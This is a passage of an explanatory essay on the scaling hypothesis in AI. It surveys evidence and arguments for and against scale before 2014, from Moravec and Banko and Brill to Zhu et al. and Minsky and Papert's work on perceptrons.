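# The scaling hypothesis: who doubted it before 2014 and what the evidence since has shown

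## What the scaling hypothesis claims

The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple learning algorithms produce ever more intelligence as data, computing power and model size grow. On this view, artificial intelligence (AI) was held back for most of its history more by a shortage of data and computing power than by the lack of a theory of thought. The best-known statement of the hypothesis is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). AI companies have since invested very large sums based on the idea, and researchers still disagree about how much of it is true. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount arises because people use the same name for several different claims.

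### Learning from examples

A program can be trained solely to guess the next word of a text. Given "the cat jumped on the", a phrase from the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its first guesses are worthless because its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start at random values. The program is then shown the true next word, such as "table". A learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, calculates for each parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made "table" more probable, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. The program then moves to the next word, and the cycle repeats billions of times. Nobody tells it what a cat or a noun is, and nobody has to label the text, because the word that actually comes next serves as the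 correct answer.

A model is the program together with its parameters, and its size is the number of parameters. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that prompted Branwen's essay, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Such models process and predict tokens, units of text that are usually words or parts of words. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Branwen puts the compute used to train GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations performed in a day at 10¹⁵ per second.

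Loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average of −log₂ p over all the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a quarter gives 2 bits, and one in a thousand gives about 10. Researchers judge a model on text kept out of its training, because a low loss on familiar text may only mean that the model has memorised it. This failure, called overfitting, occurs when a model fits its training examples, noise included, so closely that it performs worse on new ones.

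Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Developers now usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of by imitating examples.

A learning curve plots a system's error or accuracy against the amount of training data. Many such curves follow a power law, y = a·xᵏ, in which multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by another fixed factor. For example, doubling the side of a square always quadruples its area. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For loss, the exponent k is negative, so the line slopes down. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a line, giving loss as a function of model size, data or compute.

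The exponents are small, so even a regular power law can require very large increases in scale to reduce error. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report exponents from −0.07 to −0.35 in early measurements across vision, language and audio. Ten times the scale cuts the error by a little more than half at −0.35, but by only 15 per cent at −0.07, where halving the error takes about 20,000 times the scale.

### Branwen's statement of 2020

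Branwen, an independent essayist, had thought that larger models were starting to show diminishing returns by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3's loss kept falling along the forecast line. He was more surprised that GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token and had added no mechanism for learning this way. He took this as support for the radical view that intelligence comes from applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to diverse experience at a scale that was then out of reach.

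An artificial neural network consists of connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to other units. Most of a model's parameters are these weights.

The variety of the training data matters as much as its quantity. Training finds whatever lowers the loss most easily, and when the examples are few or narrow, that is often memorising them. Branwen uses addition as an example. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would take up, so it memorises a small collection. The internet contains far too many sums for that, and past some point the easiest way to predict them all is to add. Branwen presents this explanation as likely, not established. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-1 and GPT-2, gave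 a similar account in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026). He said that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of literary text, did not generalise well to other kinds of writing, and that generalisation began with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad scrape of web pages.

Branwen distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that once researchers find one architecture (a plan for wiring up the units) that scales easily and can be applied fairly uniformly, they need only train bigger and bigger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Branwen compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. The weak version, which he ascribes to the AI company DeepMind, also requires a great deal of compute, but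 researchers would use it to search for the right algorithms. They would have to reproduce the mammalian brain module by module, inventing and tuning each piece, which they could then scale up. Branwen was describing DeepMind as an outsider, and he was unsure whether the description fitted Shane Legg, one of the company's founders.

So the weak and strong versions differ on how many inventions are still to come, not on whether scaling is useful.

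### What "simple" means

In this debate, a simple learning algorithm is a general method with little built-in knowledge of the task. The alternatives are hand-written rules, such as a grammar written by linguists for a translation program, and specialised modules, such as a separate component for arithmetic or for tracking who is who in a story. The next-word program above has neither, so its training cycle would run unchanged on French, computer code or chess moves written as text.

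In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, contrasted programs that drew on human knowledge of a task with general methods of search and learning. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin summarise the essay, over seventy years of AI research the knowledge-based programs repeatedly did well for a while in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and then the general methods overtook them as computers got faster.

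A simple system can still be large and hard to build. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody designed, and it takes skilled engineers to run. Simplicity is also a matter of degree, since somebody has to choose the architecture, and some architectures contain assumptions about the data. A convolutional network, for instance, builds in some knowledge about images by applying the same small pattern detectors at every position. But this is very little built-in knowledge compared with a rule book, and perhaps compared with a brain. Amodei points out that language models start from random weights, while a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs.

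### Three claims under one name

The predictability claim is that error falls in a regular, forecastable way as scale grows. It is the easiest part of the hypothesis to test, and it would be false if loss stopped falling while compute kept rising. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg, 2026) judges scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range and notes cases where simple scaling laws break down.

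The hypothesis also makes an ability claim, that lower prediction error brings useful abilities such as common sense and reasoning. It needs this claim because a falling loss curve does not by itself show intelligence. Branwen argues for the claim by describing what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls during training. His figures are rough and only for illustration. Guessing at random among the 256 values of a byte gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is common and "z" rare, and that spaces come every few letters, lowers the loss to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it to just under 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. Between 1 and 2, the text sounds human for a few lines but then becomes inconsistent, for example by treating a living character as dead.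 People doing the same task reach about 0.7.

He argues that the remaining gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong, such as cause and effect, what different people know, and whether ice cream melts in a freezer. A model that predicted as well as a person in every possible text, including trick questions, would have to get all of these right.

The argument is strongest for a model that has reached the lowest possible loss and much weaker for one that hasn't. If a sentence says that Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, any reader notices the mistake. Yet Branwen estimates that a model that guessed such pronouns at random would have a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always got them right. A tiny fall in loss can therefore make a model's text much more sensible, but a model can also reach a very good loss and still lack an ability like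 this one. Branwen admits that the argument long struck him as a kind of magic trick. It gave no assurance that real training would reach the lowest possible loss with the available text and on computers that anyone could build.

He also acknowledged the gap between the predictability claim and the ability claim. He extended GPT-3's curve to a thousand times as much compute and calculated that the loss would fall from about 1.73 to 1.24. He then asked what a model with that loss could do, and answered that he did not know and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did.

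Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that if believers say only that new abilities will appear, without saying which or when, no result could prove them wrong. (They call the predictability claim the "weak" hypothesis and the emergence of new abilities the "strong" one, which is not how Branwen uses the words.) The objection is fair against the vague form of the claim. It has less force where a sceptic has said in advance that learning from data could never deliver a specific ability, because that prediction can be checked.

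The sufficiency claim is the strongest. It holds that scale is enough for human-level intelligence, with no fundamentally new idea. Amodei comes close to holding this view. In "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he dates to 2017, he listed seven things that matter: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep benefiting from scale, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. He told Patel that clever new methods beyond these matter little. He put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent, with some doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel.

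Even if scaling is sufficient, it could require too much compute to be practical. In a calculation he called irresponsible, Branwen assumed that GPT-3 had twice a human's loss and used the scaling curve to estimate how much compute would close the gap. The result was about 2.2 million times what GPT-3 had used, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020.

Ilya Sutskever accepts the predictability claim but rejects the sufficiency claim. He co-founded OpenAI, and Branwen counts him among the few who believed in scale early. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that scaling up pretraining had reliably given better results. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". When some readers took this to mean that scaling was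 over, he corrected them within days, saying that improvement would not stall but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

Sutton seems to have reached a similar view by different reasoning. Patel, who had interviewed him, paraphrased his argument but was not sure Sutton would accept the paraphrase. In Patel's version, a system with the core of human learning would not need so much data, or special practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet, so the companies are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei granted that models train on trillions of tokens and that no human sees trillions of words. He called this a genuine puzzle and guessed that it would not matter. The two positions differ mainly over what the inefficiency indicates.

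The dispute over sufficiency is partly about what counts as a new idea. Amodei treats reinforcement learning on top of pretraining as the same hypothesis with a second objective. Sutskever was reluctant to call it scaling, and said that with a wholly new way of training it becomes unclear whether one is scaling or just using resources well. Genewein and colleagues list scaling and changes of paradigm as separate routes to more capable AI, which may run in parallel. If "scale" is defined loosely enough, the sufficiency claim could hardly fail, so it has content only if a really different learning method would count against it.

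### An old idea with a recent name

Branwen presents the hypothesis as an old belief of a few connectionists, the researchers who worked on neural networks when most of the field did not. He relies mainly on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that research on intelligent machines had stalled for thirty of its first fifty years for lack of computing power, and who expected affordable machines to rival the human brain in the 2020s. When Branwen first took an interest in AI, in 2004, such forecasts looked to him like numerology, because no general algorithm at the time improved just by being given more compute.

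In his follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that people scoffed at GPT-3 when it was released, and that within half a year researchers were saying they had expected the result all along. He still thought believers in scaling were a small minority of the field. These are the impressions of a partisan, and no count supports them. But hindsight of this kind is common enough that what people wrote before the results came in is better evidence of what they believed than what they said afterward.

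## The case for scale before 2014

Most researchers who argued for scale before 2014 made narrower cases than Branwen's. They found that one kind of program kept improving with more data or a larger network, and they advised colleagues to try scaling up before inventing another algorithm. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whom Branwen relies on, made a much broader argument that started from the size of the brain.

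### Moravec's argument from hardware

Moravec came to his view in the early 1970s, while working on simple stereoscopic vision for computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that the mainframe he used was far too slow to do even this in real time, so doing the work of a whole nervous system was even further out of reach. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

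Moravec set out his calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion instructions per second (1,000 MIPS, or millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec extended the long fall in computer prices and expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared brains with hardware trends in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and made a case for superhuman AI within the first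 third of the 21st century.

Moravec also used the argument to explain AI's poor record. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, barely enough to match an insect. Laboratories had used the progress to buy cheaper machines, partly from necessity and partly because many people thought the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess was the main exception to the earlier stagnation because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines, and chess programs had improved steadily for forty years.

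Faster computers would be of limited use if people still had to write every rule by hand, but Moravec thought that learning would take over as computing power grew. He pointed to programs that read printed text. At 10 MIPS, these used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones learned everything that way. He also argued from genetics that the brain consists largely of regular structures that learning then shapes. An insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, but a human has 100 billion neurons and only a few billion bits of genome. His view is close to the strong version of the scaling hypothesis that Branwen later described.

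If computers double in speed every year, as Moravec believed they were doing in the late 1990s, a hundredfold error in scaling up from a retina to a whole brain moves the date by less than seven years. His own estimate of the total rose a hundredfold, from 10¹² operations per second in 1974 to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, as he changed the basis of the comparison. His second check was less convincing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction.

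A bigger difficulty is that a fast enough computer still needs a program. Moravec expected that powerful machines would give researchers somewhere to develop one, and the history of reading and speech programs was some evidence for this. His figure of 100 million MIPS also covered only running a mind, not training one. At one operation per instruction, a machine of that speed would take about a century to do the arithmetic used to train GPT-3. Moravec did foresee that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training and copy the results into each robot. A computer that powerful would do GPT-3's training arithmetic in about five weeks.

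Among the early believers, Moravec came closest to claiming that scale was sufficient, because he treated computing power as the main obstacle to intelligent machines. He had no measurements of how a learning program's error fell with scale, and the researchers who had them were working on much smaller problems.

### A thousand times more text

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, two Microsoft researchers, wanted a better grammar checker. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they explain that they decided to test the effect of using much more text before looking for a better algorithm or giving the existing ones more elaborate information about each sentence.

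Banko and Brill studied the task of choosing between words that writers confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". The program receives a sentence with the word removed and has to pick the right one from the context. Any well-edited text already contains the correct answers, yet researchers had always trained their programs for this task on less than a million words. Stopping there seemed reasonable, because when Banko and Brill plotted a learning curve up to a million words for winnow, the best method reported for the task, the curve appeared to be levelling off.

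They then collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (2001) describes how they trained five standard learning programs on it without tuning them. They tested the programs on ten pairs of words, including "then" and "than", in a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text.

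The simplest program only counted neighbouring words. If it had seen the same words before and after the gap in training, it chose the answer that had occurred most often between them. If not, it tried the preceding word alone, then the following word alone, and then chose the more common word of the pair. With 10 million words of training text, this program beat every other program trained on one million. Even the worst of the five programs beat the best result from one million words once it had about 20 million.

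The curves were log-linear and still rising at a billion words, with each tenfold increase in text adding about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. (One of the five programs could not run on more than 100 million words.) Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the curves must flatten eventually, but the programs were nowhere near levelling off at the amount of text researchers normally used. The ranking also changed, with the simple counting program going from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion. Researchers at the time often published small improvements over one another's programs on small collections of text, and Banko and Brill saw no reason to think that such comparisons would hold with more data.

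For two of their word pairs, raising the training text from a million words to a billion cut the error on "then" and "than" from 3.8 to 1.2 per cent, and on "among" and "between" from 18.2 to 9.8 per cent. A power law through the two end points has an exponent of about −0.16 for the first pair and −0.09 for the second, within the range that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report for much later systems. Two points cannot establish a power law, but these 2001 results already showed error falling slowly as the training text grew.

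Banko and Brill also examined the mistakes that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent of the sampled cases, the sentence contained an informative word that the program had not met in training, so more text might have helped. In 42 per cent, the context was ambiguous given the information the program used, and Banko and Brill concluded that more data would not help. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for example, the words close to "you're" do not show which word is correct. Such cases might need connections between distant words, or an understanding of the sentence. This is a serious limit on scaling data alone for programs that look at a few features of the nearby words, but it leaves open what a program could do if it learned for itself what to look for in a longer passage.

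The data also had to be correct. Most language tasks of the time needed examples labelled by hand, so the two researchers tried to have programs do the labelling. They trained ten classifiers on a million words, let them label more text, and kept only the answers on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent as they added 100 million words, then fell to 95.9 per cent at 500 million. With a billion words of correctly labelled text, it reached 98.8 per cent. They estimated that paying people to check the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would cost about $15 million, though finding the likely errors automatically could make it much cheaper. Training a model to predict the next word avoids this expense because it needs no hand labelling.

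James Curran and Miles Osborne replied in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002). They estimated how often each single word occurs, a task that sounds far easier, and tracked the estimates through a billion words of text. Many estimates stabilized, but those for some words never did. They concluded that large collections were not enough by themselves and that researchers also had to attend to the statistical model. This qualifies Banko and Brill's advice more than it contradicts their result, which was only that their programs kept improving.

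Their experiment was good evidence for the predictability claim over a thousandfold range of data, though only for one task. It provided little evidence about the ability claim, because choosing between "then" and "than" is much simpler than common-sense reasoning.

### Translation from trillions of words

In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google trained language models for a translation system on up to 2 trillion tokens, about two thousand times as much text as Banko and Brill had used. Like GPT-3, these models predicted the next word, but they did it by counting word sequences.

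A statistical system for translating French to English searches for the English sentence e that maximizes P(e) × P(f | e), where f is the French sentence. The system estimates P(f | e), the probability of the French given the English, from texts that exist in both languages. The language model estimates P(e), the probability that anyone would write the English sentence. It can learn this from English text alone, which is far more plentiful.

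A patent application by Brants and colleagues (2008) explains how such a model works, using the phrase "the red wheelbarrow". In the simplest version, the model multiplies the probability that a sentence begins with "the", the probability that "red" follows "the", and the probability that "wheelbarrow" follows "red". It gets each probability by counting, so if "red" occurs a million times and "red wheelbarrow" a hundred times, the last one is one in ten thousand. Longer sequences, known as n-grams, capture more of the context, but most long sequences never occur in the training text, however large it is, and a count of zero would make the probability of the whole sentence zero.

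Standard methods deal with this by taking some probability from the sequences that did occur and sharing it among those that did not. The Google team used a cruder method, which it named Stupid Backoff. When the model could not find a sequence, it dropped the earliest word, looked up what remained, and multiplied the result by a penalty. The resulting scores did not add up to one, as probabilities must, but the model could calculate them with little computation for up to 300 billion n-grams. As the training text grew, the method's quality approached that of the best standard method.

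Here better text prediction contributed to a useful ability, which gives the ability claim some early support. That support is limited because engineers had built the translation system around the language model and given the model a specific job. GPT-3 had no such system around it when it picked up new tasks from examples in its input.

### Two million photographs

In *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs* (2007, revised 2008), James Hays and Alexei Efros found that more data could bring a sudden improvement rather than a gradual one. Their program filled the hole left by cutting an unwanted object out of a photograph. Earlier programs copied texture from elsewhere in the same picture, which works for grass or brick but not for a missing roof. Hays and Efros's program copied from other people's pictures, about 2.3 million of which they downloaded from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

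The program divides a photograph into a four-by-four grid and records roughly which way the edges run and what the colours are in each square. It finds the pictures with the most similar records, looks in them for a piece that fits the border of the hole, and blends it in. It then offers the user its twenty best attempts. Nobody labelled the photographs, and the program cannot recognise objects. With a collection of ten thousand pictures, the matching results were "very discouraging", because the closest match was usually a different sort of scene that happened to have similar edges. There was "a qualitative leap in performance" with a million pictures, because the collection then often contained a scene that really was similar.

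Hays and Efros asked twenty people to say which pictures were real. The participants judged 37 per cent of the program's pictures to be real, against 10 per cent for an earlier method. They judged only 87 per cent of the genuine photographs to be real, because looking so hard had made them suspicious. The program still failed on unusual scenes and sometimes pasted in half an object. Earlier methods did better on plain textures.

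This is evidence for the ability claim in a narrow field, since a method that had looked hopeless with ten thousand pictures became useful with a much larger collection. It is poor evidence for the predictability claim, because Hays and Efros did not fit a curve, and the results from ten thousand pictures gave them no reason to expect the improvement. They suggested that the number of meaningfully different scenes in the world might not be astronomically large, in which case a big enough collection could "brute force" many unsolved problems in vision. They supported this hope with one more project, a program that guessed where a photograph had been taken by comparing it with 6 million others, and did up to 30 times better than chance.

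### The general lesson drawn at Google

Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all at Google, turned results like these into general advice in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). The title alludes to an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner on why mathematics describes nature so well. They thought the study of language would never have theories as elegant as those of physics, because language has hundreds of thousands of words, a vast variety of constructions, and new usages every day. They advised researchers to accept this complexity and use data to capture it. They wrote that a simple program with plenty of data invariably did better than a sophisticated one with less.

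They also had an explanation for why machine learning had worked better on some language tasks than on others. Speech recognition and translation are harder than sorting documents by topic, but they had been the biggest successes. People transcribe speech and translate documents every day for practical reasons, which leaves a huge stock of examples. Labeling parts of speech has no such everyday use, so researchers had to pay experts to do it, and the experts were slow and often disagreed. Coding knowledge by hand was even less practical. The web had a trillion pages, and one project had spent $10,000 a page encoding part of a chemistry textbook well enough for a computer to reason with it.

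Halevy and colleagues believed that much of the benefit came from memorising. The best translation systems of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of phrases, and engineers added general rules only where rules worked better, as with dates and numbers. Halevy and colleagues reasoned that people make only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks a billion or so examples would come close to covering everything that mattered. Branwen later supported scale for almost the opposite reason, arguing that a very large and varied collection of data forces a network to stop memorising and find the general procedure. Both accounts favour collecting more data, but they lead to different expectations about new cases. A network that had learned how to add could solve a sum that nobody has written down, which a table of phrases cannot do.

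The difference also affected the practical advice of Halevy and colleagues. They recommended working with the words themselves and warned against abstract representations that a program derives from them, which they considered hard to learn and liable to lose information. Neural language models later used such representations, storing each word as a long list of learned numbers. Halevy and colleagues were right about the value of unlabelled text but wrong, at least for language, about which kind of model would make the most of it.

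They supported the ability claim for "many tasks" but did not make the sufficiency claim. They wrote that a trillion-word collection could provide a complete model for certain tasks, if only somebody knew how to extract it. They considered interpreting ordinary language an open scientific problem.

### Forecasting error in 1993

The clearest early support for the predictability claim came from Bell Laboratories, where researchers were training neural networks to read handwritten digits. Training a promising network on the full set of 60,000 digits took three weeks, so they wanted to know in advance whether the training would be worth the time. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues developed a way to forecast the result from smaller training sets.

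They assumed that the errors follow

E_test = a + b / l^α and E_train = a − b / l^α,

where l is the number of training examples, E_test is the error on new examples and E_train the error on the training examples themselves. A small training set is easy to overfit, so the training error starts low and the test error starts high. As l grows, both approach the same value, a. Adding the two formulas gives 2a, which does not depend on l, and subtracting them gives 2b / l^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The researchers could therefore train on a few small sets, draw the two lines, read off a, b and α, and calculate the error for any larger set.

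The exponent α determines how fast the avoidable part of the error, the gap between the test error and a, shrinks as data is added. Halving that gap takes twice the data if α = 1 and four times the data if α = ½. Theoretical work on simple classifiers had put the exponent between these two values, and the measurements agreed. Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, used a supercomputer to test similar formulas, which they already called "scaling laws", on small networks. They found the predicted fall in proportion to 1/l when there were many training examples, and a faster fall when there were fewer.

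Cortes and colleagues used their method to compare LeNet, a network for reading digits, with a modified version that had extra sets of pattern detectors. From three shorter training runs, they forecast that the new network's error on the full set would be less than half the old one's. After full training, the measured error was close to the forecast. They also warned against picking the network that did best on a small set, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples falls behind another once there are more than 15,000. Banko and Brill found the same problem eight years later in their work on words.

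Later scaling laws have much in common with this procedure, including its use in deciding whether an expensive training run is worthwhile. However, the forecast extended only a few times beyond the data behind it. The formula also includes a limit, a, below which a given network's error never falls, however much data it receives. The researchers found that on harder tasks the limit was higher and the error approached it more slowly. To lower the limit, they needed a different network, in this case one with more detectors.

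### Larger neural networks

By 2010 a few groups were making the networks themselves much larger. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Dan Cireşan and colleagues deliberately used an old-fashioned design to recognise handwritten digits. Their networks were plain stacks of units, without the convolutional structure that builds some knowledge of images into LeNet. They trained them with back-propagation, a decades-old method of working out how each weight contributes to the error. They added more layers, more units in each layer, and graphics cards to speed up the arithmetic. The best network got 0.35 per cent of the test digits wrong, a record at the time.

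They also trained it on many slightly distorted copies of the digits. This was another form of scale, but it relied on some human knowledge, such as the fact that a slanted seven is still a seven. Even so, the result counted against the view that plain networks had failed because the learning method was wrong. It supported the ability claim for one well-defined skill, two years before a large network's success in the ImageNet image-recognition contest demonstrated the same thing to a much wider audience.

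In Andrew Ng's group at Stanford University, Adam Coates and Honglak Lee plotted the accuracy of different models against the number of features each model learned from images. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* (2024), Ng recalls that every model they compared did better as they made it larger. He presented the plot at a meeting in 2010, and he gives it as his main reason for starting Google Brain, Google's deep learning (many-layered neural network) team, and making scaling up its first goal. He wanted to do this work at Google because it had the computers.

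The diagram supported the predictability claim only loosely, since Ng describes a consistent direction and not a formula that could forecast the next result. He was also recalling it about fourteen years later, after his bet had paid off. But he did act on the belief at the time, when he says it put him on the fringe of the field. He says that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading researchers on neural networks, advised him to work on inventing algorithms and not to bet on scaling.

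## The case against scale before 2014

Yoshua Bengio's advice to Ng was milder than what other critics of scaling had published. They mostly granted that more data and faster computers would help for a while, but they doubted that the improvement would last or that a program that learned this way could ever think. Some of these doubts were predictions that a certain kind of program would stop improving or would fail a certain kind of question, and later results could disprove them. Others were about what counts as understanding or as science, which test scores can't settle. Several critics held both kinds of doubt, sometimes in the same argument.

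### Where more examples stopped helping

In *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2012) tested the advice of Halevy and colleagues on a standard problem in computer vision. An object detector has to find every object of a given kind, such as a bus, in a photograph and draw a box around it. Scores in the PASCAL challenge, the field's main contest, had risen markedly since 2006. But the training sets had also grown, so nobody knew whether the gains came from better programs or more data.

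The usual object detector of the time relied on image features designed by people instead of learning its own. It divided the image into small cells and recorded which way the edges ran in each one. These records are called HOG features, for "histograms of oriented gradients". To find buses, the detector slid a template, which is a grid of weights, across the image. At each position it multiplied the features by the weights and added up the results, and it reported a bus wherever the total was high. Training set the weights so that buses got high totals and everything else got low ones. Because a bus looks different from the front and from the side, a detector could have several templates for one kind of object, each trained on its own group of pictures. Researchers could therefore scale up a detector by adding training examples, templates or both.

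Zhu and colleagues collected about ten times as many examples of 11 kinds of object as the contest supplied. They took the pictures from Flickr and paid people online to draw the boxes. They also used 900 photographs of faces seen from 13 angles. They scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent and rises as the detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

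At first, more data made the detectors worse. Training balances fitting the examples against keeping the weights small, and most detectors used one fixed setting for this balance. As the number of examples grew, that setting put more emphasis on fitting them, and the detectors overfitted. When Zhu and colleagues chose a new setting for each amount of data, adding faces improved the detector.

Awkward examples also lowered performance. A template trained only on frontal faces beat one trained on faces from every angle, although it was trained on fewer pictures. On the same training images, the frontal template made 470 errors and the all-angle one made 900. The training procedure sets no upper limit on the penalty for a badly wrong answer, so a few odd pictures can distort a whole template. Sorting the pictures by hand into cleaner groups raised performance by 2 to 5 per cent.

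Performance still levelled off for all 11 kinds of object after these corrections. It stopped improving much at about 10 templates and about 100 positive examples (pictures that contain the object) per template.

The HOG records held a good deal of information that the templates failed to use. Zhu and colleagues found this by training other detectors on the same faces with the same records. Their best collection of templates scored 76 per cent. A part-based model, which looks for the parts of a face separately and lets them shift relative to one another, scored 91 per cent when people had marked the parts in the training pictures.

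A part-based model is mathematically equivalent to a huge collection of ordinary templates, one for each arrangement of the parts. If each of P parts can be in any of L places, there are L to the power P arrangements, or about 10²⁰ for the models in this experiment. The model doesn't have to learn each arrangement separately, because they all use the same few parts. Zhu and colleagues also built an intermediate model that shared parts in this way but allowed only the arrangements in its training pictures. It scored 85 per cent. They attributed the rise from 76 to 85 per cent to sharing parts, and the rise from 85 to 91 per cent to allowing new arrangements. The intermediate model could in principle make up the difference by training on every arrangement, but that would take some 10²⁰ pictures. By contrast, 50 faces were enough to train a part-based detector as good as any then available.

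This gives the doubter an argument that applies well beyond faces and buses. A simple model learns what it can from a moderate number of examples, after which neither more examples nor more components of the same kind help much. A model with a different structure learns far more from the same information. The doubter can conclude that the simple model was limited by its structure, which more data would not have fixed.

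Zhu and colleagues explicitly considered the "big-data" hypothesis of Halevy and colleagues when they drew this conclusion. None of their models seemed likely to benefit greatly from more data at the sizes then available, and the largest gains had come from richer structure within the model. They recommended work on sharing parameters and on building objects out of parts. In a later version, *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues conjectured that the greatest gains would continue to come from better representations and from learning algorithms "that can make efficient use of large datasets". They expected large datasets to help only after somebody had invented a better way to learn from them, a forecast that could be tested against later detectors.

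Other researchers had found similar limits. In 2003 the speech scientist Roger Moore extrapolated the learning curves of speech recognisers and calculated that, to match human listeners, the recognisers would need far more recorded speech than a person hears in a lifetime. Larger neural networks did not always perform better, either. *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity* (2013) cites a 2011 experiment by a group that included Adam Coates, whose plot had encouraged Ng. The group found that k-means, a much cruder method that only sorts data into clusters, made good use of added capacity when neural network methods failed to, but did not explain why the networks failed.

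### Small problems and large ones

In the 1960s perhaps a hundred groups experimented with the perceptron, an early kind of neural network developed by Frank Rosenblatt. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both trained as mathematicians, set out to prove what such machines could and could not do. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they wrote that the experiments had generally been disappointing. The machines worked well on very simple problems but got worse very quickly as the problems became harder, and making them larger or running them longer usually did not help much.

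A perceptron decides whether a picture fits a pattern by adding up evidence. It applies many small tests φ₁, φ₂ and so on to the picture, each of which gives 1 or 0. It multiplies each result by a weight α and answers "yes" if

α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … > θ,

where θ is a fixed threshold. Learning changes the weights and the threshold, but not the tests. If each test looks at only a small patch of the picture, Minsky and Papert proved, no choice of weights will let the machine tell whether a figure is all in one piece.

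Their proof compares four figures, each made of three long parallel bars. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go to the top, the bottom bar is loose, so the figure is in two pieces and the sum must stay below the threshold. Moving only the left link to the bottom connects all three bars, so the sum must rise above the threshold. Only the tests near the left end can raise it, because nothing changes for the others. Likewise, if only the right link moves, the tests near the right end must raise the sum above the threshold. If both links move, both increases occur, so the sum is even higher and the machine wrongly outputs "connected", although the top bar is now loose.

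The machine can avoid this error if its tests cover more of the picture, but the resources required then rise steeply. Minsky and Papert showed that for a grid of 100 by 100 points, some tests must each cover many hundreds of points. There are so many possible tests of that size that a modest random selection is unlikely to include the right ones.

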